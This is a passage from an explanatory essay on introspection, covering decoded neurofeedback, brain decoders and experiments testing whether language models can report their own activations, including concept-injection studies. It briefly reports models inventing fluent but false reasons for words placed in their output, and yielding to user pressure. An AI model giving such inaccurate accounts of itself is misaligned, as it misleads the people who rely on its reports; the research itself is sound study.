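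People often expect events to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than they do. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that young academics expected a tenure decision to make a large difference to their happiness in the years that followed. But among academics whose tenure had already been decided, those who got it were not reliably happier than those who didn't. Some of this apparent error may come from how researchers ask the questions. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues argued that people predict how they will feel *about* an event, while researchers later ask them how they feel in general. When both questions were about the event, the forecasts were much more accurate. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson dispute this explanation.

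In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues tested whether people predict their feelings better by imagining an event or by learning how someone else felt about it. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some had seen his photograph and a profile he had written, while others knew only how much another woman from the same community had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large. In another experiment, people predicted how they would feel about a peer's judgement of their personality, and they were again more accurate with another person's report than with the information they needed to imagine the event. Most participants nevertheless believed that imagining it would work better.

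This is perhaps the clearest practical case of someone making a good prediction with little idea of what they are predicting. The woman with the rating knew nothing about the man, so she could hardly have imagined the conversation. Feigl's Martian could have done just as well by copying the rating. The method requires the two women to react alike. But the woman with the rating could also give the number a meaning that the Martian couldn't, because she knew what enjoyment was like from having enjoyed other things.

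### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

In neurofeedback, people see a signal computed from their brain activity and try to change it. The version called decoded neurofeedback hides from them what the signal means. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, who adapted the method to language models, describe a typical experiment with people roughly as follows:

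1. The experimenter trains a classifier on scans made beforehand. For example, the classifier might learn to estimate from someone's brain activity how much she likes a face.
2. The participant sees a face and a circle. The experimenter asks her to make the circle as large as possible but doesn't explain what determines its size.
3. A scanner records her response to the face, and the classifier turns it into a score.
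4. The circle grows or shrinks with the score.
5. She tries to make it larger by trial and error, over many rounds.
6. Afterwards, the experimenter tests whether her brain activity and behaviour have changed, for instance whether faces she had rated as neutral now seem more attractive to her.

Kaoru Amano, Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues (2016) applied the method to colour in *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas by Associative Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback*. They first recorded how each participant's early visual cortex responded to red and to green stripes. The participants then looked at colourless vertical stripes and tried to enlarge a disc, which grew when their brain activity resembled the red pattern. After three days, they were more likely to say that colourless vertical stripes looked reddish, and the effect was still there months later. They didn't realise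 that the training involved red.

Unlike RoboMary, who worked out which state she needed to be in and then put herself into it, these participants moved their brains towards a state that the experimenters had worked out, without knowing which state it was. Evidently, people can produce a brain pattern without knowing what experience it goes with.

It is harder to say whether they experienced red during the training. They may have produced the pattern without experiencing red, or with an experience too faint to notice. Experimenters usually test awareness by asking people afterwards what they thought the score measured, and someone could have had a slight impression of red without connecting it with the disc. The classifier also used activity from only part of the brain, and a partial resemblance was enough to make the disc grow. So the study doesn't show that someone can be in the complete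 brain state of seeing red without seeing red.

### What goes into a brain decoder

The classifier in Amano's experiment could recognise the red pattern only because people had looked at red stripes in the scanner. Recent decoders produce much more impressive output, including whole sentences and pictures, but they depend on known experiences in the same way. Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind Captioning* (2025) describes one that writes a sentence about what a person is watching or remembering:

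1. Six people watch more than two thousand short video clips in a scanner. The researcher therefore knows what each person was seeing during each scan.
2. Other people, who have also watched the clips, describe them in captions.
3. A language model converts each caption into a long list of numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar lists. It learned to do this from a great deal of human writing.
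4. For each viewer, a program finds the weights that best predict the caption's numbers from the brain activity.
5. The viewer watches a new clip, or recalls one from memory. The program applies the weights to the new scan and gets a new list of numbers.
6. A second language model proposes words, keeps the changes that bring the sentence's numbers closer to the list from the scan, and repeats this until it has a readable description.

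About half the time, the generated sentences correctly identified which of 100 clips a person was watching, compared with 1% by chance. Accuracy was lower for remembered clips, although it approached 40% for some participants. The participants hadn't described those clips aloud during the scan, so the decoder did reveal something private. But the method uses the stimuli in its first step and other people's reports in its second, and both language models depend on what people have written about the world they see.

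Suppose a decoder is trained on scans of a small area of someone's cortex, where activity is 8 when she looks at a red card and 2 when she looks at a green one (the numbers are invented). A new scan gives 7, which is closer to 8, so the decoder's output is "red". If an assistant had swapped the labels during training, filing the scans with 8 under "green", the same scan would produce "green" with the same confidence. Nobody could discover the mistake from the brain data without checking which card she was looking at or asking her what she saw.

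The decoder wouldn't need to be given labels if they could be deduced from the brain activity alone. Brain states could be matched to colours without labels by comparing the similarities among the brain states with those among the colours, as Kawakita and colleagues compared two groups of people, if the pattern of similarities is irregular enough. But the similarities among the colours would still come from the judgements of people who had seen them.

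A decoder doesn't always need much training data from the person whose brain it is used on. In *Semantic Language Decoding Across Participants and Stimulus Modalities*, Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth (2025) trained theirs mainly on data from people who had listened to many hours of stories. Even an hour or so of silent films was then enough to adapt it to new participants. The words still came from the first group's stories. The method also assumes that two people watching the same film are in corresponding states, which the inverted spectrum calls into question.

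Reconstructions of imagined pictures need to be interpreted with particular caution. Reese Kneeland and colleagues (2025) took systems that use brain scans to reconstruct pictures people are looking at, and tested them on scans of people imagining pictures. They reported in *NSD-Imagery* that how well a system reconstructed seen pictures was a poor guide to how well it reconstructed imagined ones. Many of these systems use an image generator that fills in plausible detail from the pictures it was trained on, so a sharp, colourful reconstruction is no evidence that the person's mental image was sharp or colourful.

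*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* treats a decoder's independence from the stimulus and from background knowledge as matters of degree. Decoders have improved in both respects, and they can describe scenes that nobody saw during training. They do this by combining features that people did see, rather like Hume's man with his shades of blue. This method would not work for an experience unlike any in the training data. If researchers scanned the gene-therapy patient while she looked at her bedspread, a decoder trained on people with ordinary sight might well produce the words "red flowers". It could not describe the glow unless somebody had already been scanned while seeing a similar glow and had reported it.

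## Whether language models can predict their own internal states

Researchers who have a language model on their own computers can check whether its claims about its own activations are true, which is much harder to do with a person's claims about her own brain. Activations are the numbers a model computes between taking in text and producing an output. The model converts each chunk of text into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through dozens of layers that alter them, and uses the result to assign a probability to every possible next chunk. Researchers can read and change any number the model computes, whereas a brain scanner gives a blurred record of part of what a brain is doing.

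### Two tests for introspection

A model can make true claims about itself without introspecting. A model that outputs "I am a neural network with many layers" is right, but probably only because its training text contained similar sentences.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that evidence of introspection has to meet two conditions. One is privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that an observer of one's inputs and outputs lacks. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger. Other people have to infer from someone's face or words that she is hungry, but she doesn't. For a language model, the observer can be a second model given the same text. If the second model answers questions about the first model's state as well as the first model does, the first model's answers are no evidence that it used anything except the text.

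The other condition, which Singh and colleagues call second-order computation, is that the answer comes from a representation *of* the activations and not merely from the activations. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative uses its activations to do so, but this would not normally be called introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to a "reflective" computer program, which not only uses the values in its memory, as an ordinary program does, but can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

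Self-monitoring in language models is hard to test for, because a very simple mechanism can produce accurate reports. One line of code could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports might nearly always be right, but it would not be monitoring anything in the sense Singh and colleagues mean. They think researchers will eventually need evidence about how a model is organised inside, as well as how accurate its answers are.

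This standard is demanding, as they acknowledge. It fits theories like Lycan's, which treat introspection as a kind of inner perception. Other philosophers think people know their own minds through much the same inferences they use to understand anyone else, and a model could more easily meet a standard based on that view.

### Guessing one's own temperature

A small dispute from 2025 about a model's temperature shows why the outside observer matters. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks the next word. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would continue "The elephant was" with "grey" 80% of the time and "purple" 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it would pick "grey" 94% of the time, and at 2 only 67%. The model has no direct access to this setting, and it can't have learned the value in training, since the user chooses it for each conversation.

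Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done, so they concluded that it was most likely imitating human writers.

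Comșa and Shanahan found a better example in a model's temperature setting. When they simply asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes confused it with body temperature. But a model can look at text it has just produced, judge how adventurous it is, and infer the setting. The temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the answer, so they counted a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection.

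In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a self-report can be accurate, and partly caused by the state it describes, without being introspective. A man who reads his temperature off a thermometer can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever helps cause his report, but he has not introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

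They then asked four newer models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), in some cases specifying that it should be factual or "crazy". Each model then had to judge its own temperature from what it had written. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. Other models shown the same prompts and sentences guessed the temperature about as well as the model that had written them.

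That last result is weaker than it sounds, because none of the models did better than chance. It shows that writing the sentence gave a model no advantage, but not that an observer can infer the temperature from it. The models also differed from those in the original study, for which Comșa and Shanahan had picked an older version of Gemini because its text varied more with temperature. Perhaps that version could tell its own temperature, but anyone who read its sentences would have had the same evidence, so Song and colleagues' main point would still hold.

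### Predicting one's own behaviour

Armstrong assumed that his imaginary network mAIry could predict its own reactions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real models can predict theirs, and whether they do so better than an observer who has studied them closely.

Researchers asked models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it were told to continue a list of animals, or whether it would answer a question about prices with the option that made more money. The researchers could check each prediction by giving the model the prompt in a separate conversation. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

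At first the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in the training. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B:

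| Model whose behaviour was in question | Correct when it predicted itself | Correct when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour much less well than Llama predicted its own, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model in general. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped. The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how variable their own answers were. For example, if a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer should be "a" 70% of the time. The models' predictions about themselves came closer to such proportions than another model's predictions did, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer.

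In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 of another model's answers. This changed its behaviour on other prompts too, but the new training included no examples of predicting the changed behaviour. For prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its predictions therefore didn't rely only on facts about itself learned in the earlier training.

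Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. When a model is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it first computes the continuation internally, say "Fuji", and then finds the letter "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Presumably, no model can compose a whole story internally before it produces its first word. Models also did not always predict their own behavior better than another model could. Llama predicted whether it would give in to pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5%.

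If self-simulation is the right explanation, these models pass the test of privileged access but not the other test. Singh and colleagues interpret the result this way. Similarly, a person asked for the second letter of the first animal that comes to mind can wait for an animal to come to mind and then spell it. She has an advantage over other people because the process that produces the animal is in her head, but she needn't know anything about it.

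It is also unclear how much the advantage depends on the predictor being the same model as the one it predicts. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) pointed out that *Looking Inward* did not control for how similar the two models were. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the researchers who controlled for this similarity found no further advantage for self-prediction. An exact copy of Llama, though an outside observer, would presumably predict Llama as well as Llama does, because it could run the same computation.

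### Labels made from activations

So far the models had to predict their outputs. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, asked whether a model can predict its activations. Their method is based on neurofeedback and goes roughly as follows:

1. The researchers run a model on sentences that describe moral or immoral actions and record its activations.
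2. They choose a direction among the activations, which means a weight for each number. One direction came from a probe, a simple classifier that they had trained to tell the moral sentences from the immoral ones by the activations alone. Others were the directions along which the activations varied most.
3. They multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. Suppose there were only two activations, 3 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.6. The total would be 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8.
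4. Sentences with high totals get the label 1, and the others get 0.
5. The model sees a series of sentences with their labels but no explanation of where the labels come from. It then has to give the label for a new sentence.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and higher for directions that captured more of the variation. Even so, the model did much worse than an ideal observer of the activations could have. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of what goes on inside them.

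The labels also depend on what the sentences say, so a model could predict them without monitoring its activations. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" will usually get one label, and the same sentence with "hated" the other. A model could learn that label 1 goes with decent behaviour and label new sentences on that basis, as a human reader could.

In one test of this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality. The new labels were still facts about the model's activations, but nobody could guess them from what the sentences meant. The model's accuracy dropped nearly to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

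For the directions of greatest variation, classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. These classifiers were trained only on the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer processes them, so they had no access to anything the model computed afterward.

The classifiers show that the task can be done without privileged access, but they don't show that the model does it that way. The model may have failed with shuffled labels only because the task was too hard. It had to find one arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a limited number of examples. A person might have excellent access to her own feelings and still fail to learn a label that depended on an arbitrary mixture of them. But the burden of proof is on those who claim that the models introspect, and given these controls, the original result is only weak evidence for that claim.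 Li and colleagues had themselves said that their method needn't reveal any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples.

A related study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), used conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt said, such as a prompt saying that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured from the activations how strongly the model represented each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that created the conflict. When predicting how strongly Google's Gemma 3 27B represented the true answer, the classifiers were right 57% of the time and the model 48%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the levels largely reflect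 how common the names are.

In a more interesting experiment from the same study, the researchers altered the model's activations, and its predictions changed accordingly. They took this as evidence that the model was monitoring itself. The result does show that the predictions depend on the activations, but so does every output of a language model, and altering them might simply have disturbed how the model processed the names.

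### The same sentence fifty times

In their version of neurofeedback, Aoki and colleagues made the model output the same sentence every time, which removed the cue that Li and colleagues had left in place. After each repetition, the model received a score from 0 to 100 that a probe had computed from its activations. It was told to make the score as high as possible, but not what the score measured, which could be how positive the activations were, for example. Since the words never changed, the model couldn't raise the score by writing something more cheerful.

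The experiment tested four models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on film reviews, descriptions of moral and immoral acts, and true and false statements. Each session lasted 50 turns. The score rewarded one kind of activation in some sessions, rewarded the opposite kind in others, and was random in the rest. A model that controlled its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

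With the film reviews, the activations in the middle layer drifted towards the positive whichever way the scoring worked, so most of the change had nothing to do with the feedback. The comparisons at the end of the sessions covered five layers per model and two ways of measuring the result, and 45 of the 120 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction. But 24 of the 45 were from the film reviews, and one of the Qwen models accounted for 19. All the effects were small, and the difference in the probe's output was always less than half a standard deviation.

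Forty-five is far more than chance should produce, so some of these sessions probably show a real effect. Aoki and colleagues say only that the models didn't show reliable control, and that failing their test doesn't rule out the ability. They used fairly small models by current standards. The task may also be harder than the human version, which can run for days and leave lasting changes in the brain, whereas a model's weights don't change during a conversation.

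*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) follows up this work by separating two ways a model might control its activations. The model might use its access to them to choose sentences that score well, or it might change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. If a different model writes the sentences, the first model can't choose them, so any genuine control must come from how it processes them. As the title indicates, the study found limited control.

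People can also control a brain pattern without knowing what it represents, as those who learned to produce the pattern for red did. A model that reliably raised its score might likewise not know what it was controlling.

### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided the problem of cues in the text by changing a model's activations directly and asking the model whether it had detected anything.

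To find the activations that represent bread, for example, he recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. He then added the bread pattern to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The yes had to come first because the model could otherwise have started talking about bread and then inferred from its own words that something was wrong.

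Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. It did best with abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal". In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

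Lindsey wants a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes, without that dependence running through the model's earlier output. He also wants the model to represent that it is in the state before reporting it. Asking the model whether it detects an injection, a yes-or-no question, is meant to help test for this. If an injection of "love" just makes the word "love" more likely, the model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without representing anything about itself. That effect doesn't explain why the model would first say that it had detected an injection. Lindsey regards such answers as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, and says that he hasn't demonstrated such a representation.

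In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the bread pattern into its activations from before the word appeared, it was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. This didn't happen when he injected the pattern after the word. So the model's answer seems to draw partly on its earlier activations and not just on whether the word fits the conversation. However, the made-up reasons read just as fluently as the correct answers, so a fluent explanation may still be false.

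### Noticing that something has changed

One explanation of such results is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Injections raised the probability of "yes" as much for questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Lindsey found no such increase when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, so this isn't a good explanation of his results, but it is a reason to distrust similar findings in small models.

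In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When a concept was injected in the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time and Llama 31.7%. Even in the best layers for naming, Qwen named the right concept only 13.9% of the time and Llama 12.9%.

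Qwen claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 3,542 of those cases (74.8%) it named "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models had vaguely detected the injected concept, their mistakes should have been close to it in meaning, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, they gave common, concrete, pleasant words regardless of what the researchers had injected.

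Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On their view, a model can name the concept correctly because the injection makes it more likely to mention that concept anyway. For further evidence, they made the model say the concept word, such as "Bread", earlier in the conversation. This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4, so the two seem to depend on different processes. Their conclusion resembles Schachter and Singer's account of unexplained arousal.

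Their controls also show that the detection is delicate. In many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Even in one of the better layers, injections led it to report the feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The researchers still think there is a real effect, because in the layers where they trusted the result, Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these other answers.

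In Lindsey's design, the activations are unusual on exactly the trials where someone has tampered with them, so a model that detects anything unusual will seem to detect tampering. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Lindsey's results had replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B when the only trials were normal ones and injections, but the models often classified the new trials as injections too. When they could also answer that the prompt had manipulated them, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

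This is good evidence that the reports aren't specifically about tampering, but it is less clear that it counts against introspection. If a surgeon's electrode or a hypnotist's suggestion made someone think constantly of bread, she might be unable to tell which was responsible but still know that she was thinking of bread. Singh and colleagues agree that monitoring a state and knowing where it came from are different abilities. They argue that a general sensitivity to oddness, which need not involve representing one's own states, explains the reports equally well.

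We can't tell from these results how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the most capable models in Lindsey's study and performed best, which suggests that the ability may grow. But among the other models, the more capable ones didn't consistently do better, and the final stages of training mattered a good deal. Models trained only to predict text, which is the first stage, reported injections about as often without one as with one. The groups that repeated his experiment couldn't alter the activations of Anthropic's models, so they used open models.

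### Teaching models to describe their activations

If models are poor at describing their activations, researchers can try to teach them. Some methods that Aoki and colleagues review copy activations from one run of a model into another run, with a prompt such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message", and train or prompt the model to put them into words. Lindsey remarks that this gets a model to interpret its activations without any awareness that they are its own. The method is a decoder, and a better one than any we have for brains. But the model in the second run is like a person looking at an autocerebroscope, an imagined device that displays the viewer's own brain activity, and the method does not require the activations to be the model's own.

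Other researchers train models to report what influences their choices. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions in which each consideration had a randomly chosen weight, such as how much a flat's size should count against its price. The model could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices, and further training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have guessed them from what people usually care about. But Singh and colleagues note that it may be relying on stored knowledge about itself, which the training could have left behind, rather than observing the decision as it happens. People often rely on such knowledge too. Someone may know she cares more about size than price because she has come to think of herself that way, without noticing it in the choice she is making now.

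Training also makes success harder to interpret. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* aimed to teach small models to introspect, and used tests on which a general tendency to say yes wouldn't help. A model that passes such tests after training has learned to turn some feature of its activations into the right words. Singh and colleagues left trained models out of their study because training might create a special mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general ability. This distinction matters less to someone who only wants reliable reports, provided they stay reliable on questions unlike those used in training. That mostly didn't happen in *Looking Inward*, where learning to predict their own answers didn't consistently improve the models' results on other tests of self-knowledge.

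### Reporting a state and having an experience

Suppose a future model names the injected concept every time, never reports an injection that didn't happen, and can tell an injection from a suggestion in the prompt. Suppose researchers also find the part of the network that represents the altered activations and show that this part produces the reports. The model would then pass both tests, and it would be reasonable to say it knows about some of its own states.

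Even if a language model can predict its own internal states, it doesn't follow that there is anything it is like to be in them. Researchers can compare the word "bread" with the pattern they added, but Lindsey had nothing to compare with Opus 4.1's description of the effect of injecting "poetry" as "like a gentle intrusion or a whisper". He thinks such details may be embellishments, and he doesn't try to settle whether models have subjective experience. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how open models detect such interventions and makes no claim about experience. Comșa and Shanahan presume that their example of introspection involves no experience.

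Binder and colleagues hope that one could eventually ask an introspective model whether it is suffering and get an answer that doesn't just repeat its training text, which would be better than the answers people get now. But the researchers could train and test self-prediction only because they could compare the model's predictions with what it did, and nobody has correct answers about suffering to compare with. Relying on the model's answer would mean assuming that a model which correctly predicts the second letter of its next word is also right about whether it feels anything. Models have mostly failed to generalize even to tasks much closer to the ones they were trained on.

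Failing the tests wouldn't show that a model has no experiences, either. Bats can't report their neural activity, but Nagel had good reasons to think that they have experiences.

The second test would be more relevant if a higher-order theory of consciousness were true. On these theories, a state is conscious, roughly, when its owner represents herself as being in it. The study of conflicting beliefs looked for self-monitoring because such theories treat it as a sign of consciousness. If one of them is true, a model that really represented its own states would have something that matters for experience. But a model could pass the test whether or not the theory was true, so the evidence for the theory would have to come from elsewhere. Someone who accepted both the theory and the result would learn only that the model has an experience when researchers inject "bread". She would know what caused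 the experience and how it affected the model's output, as Mary did with red, but she could still wonder what it was like.
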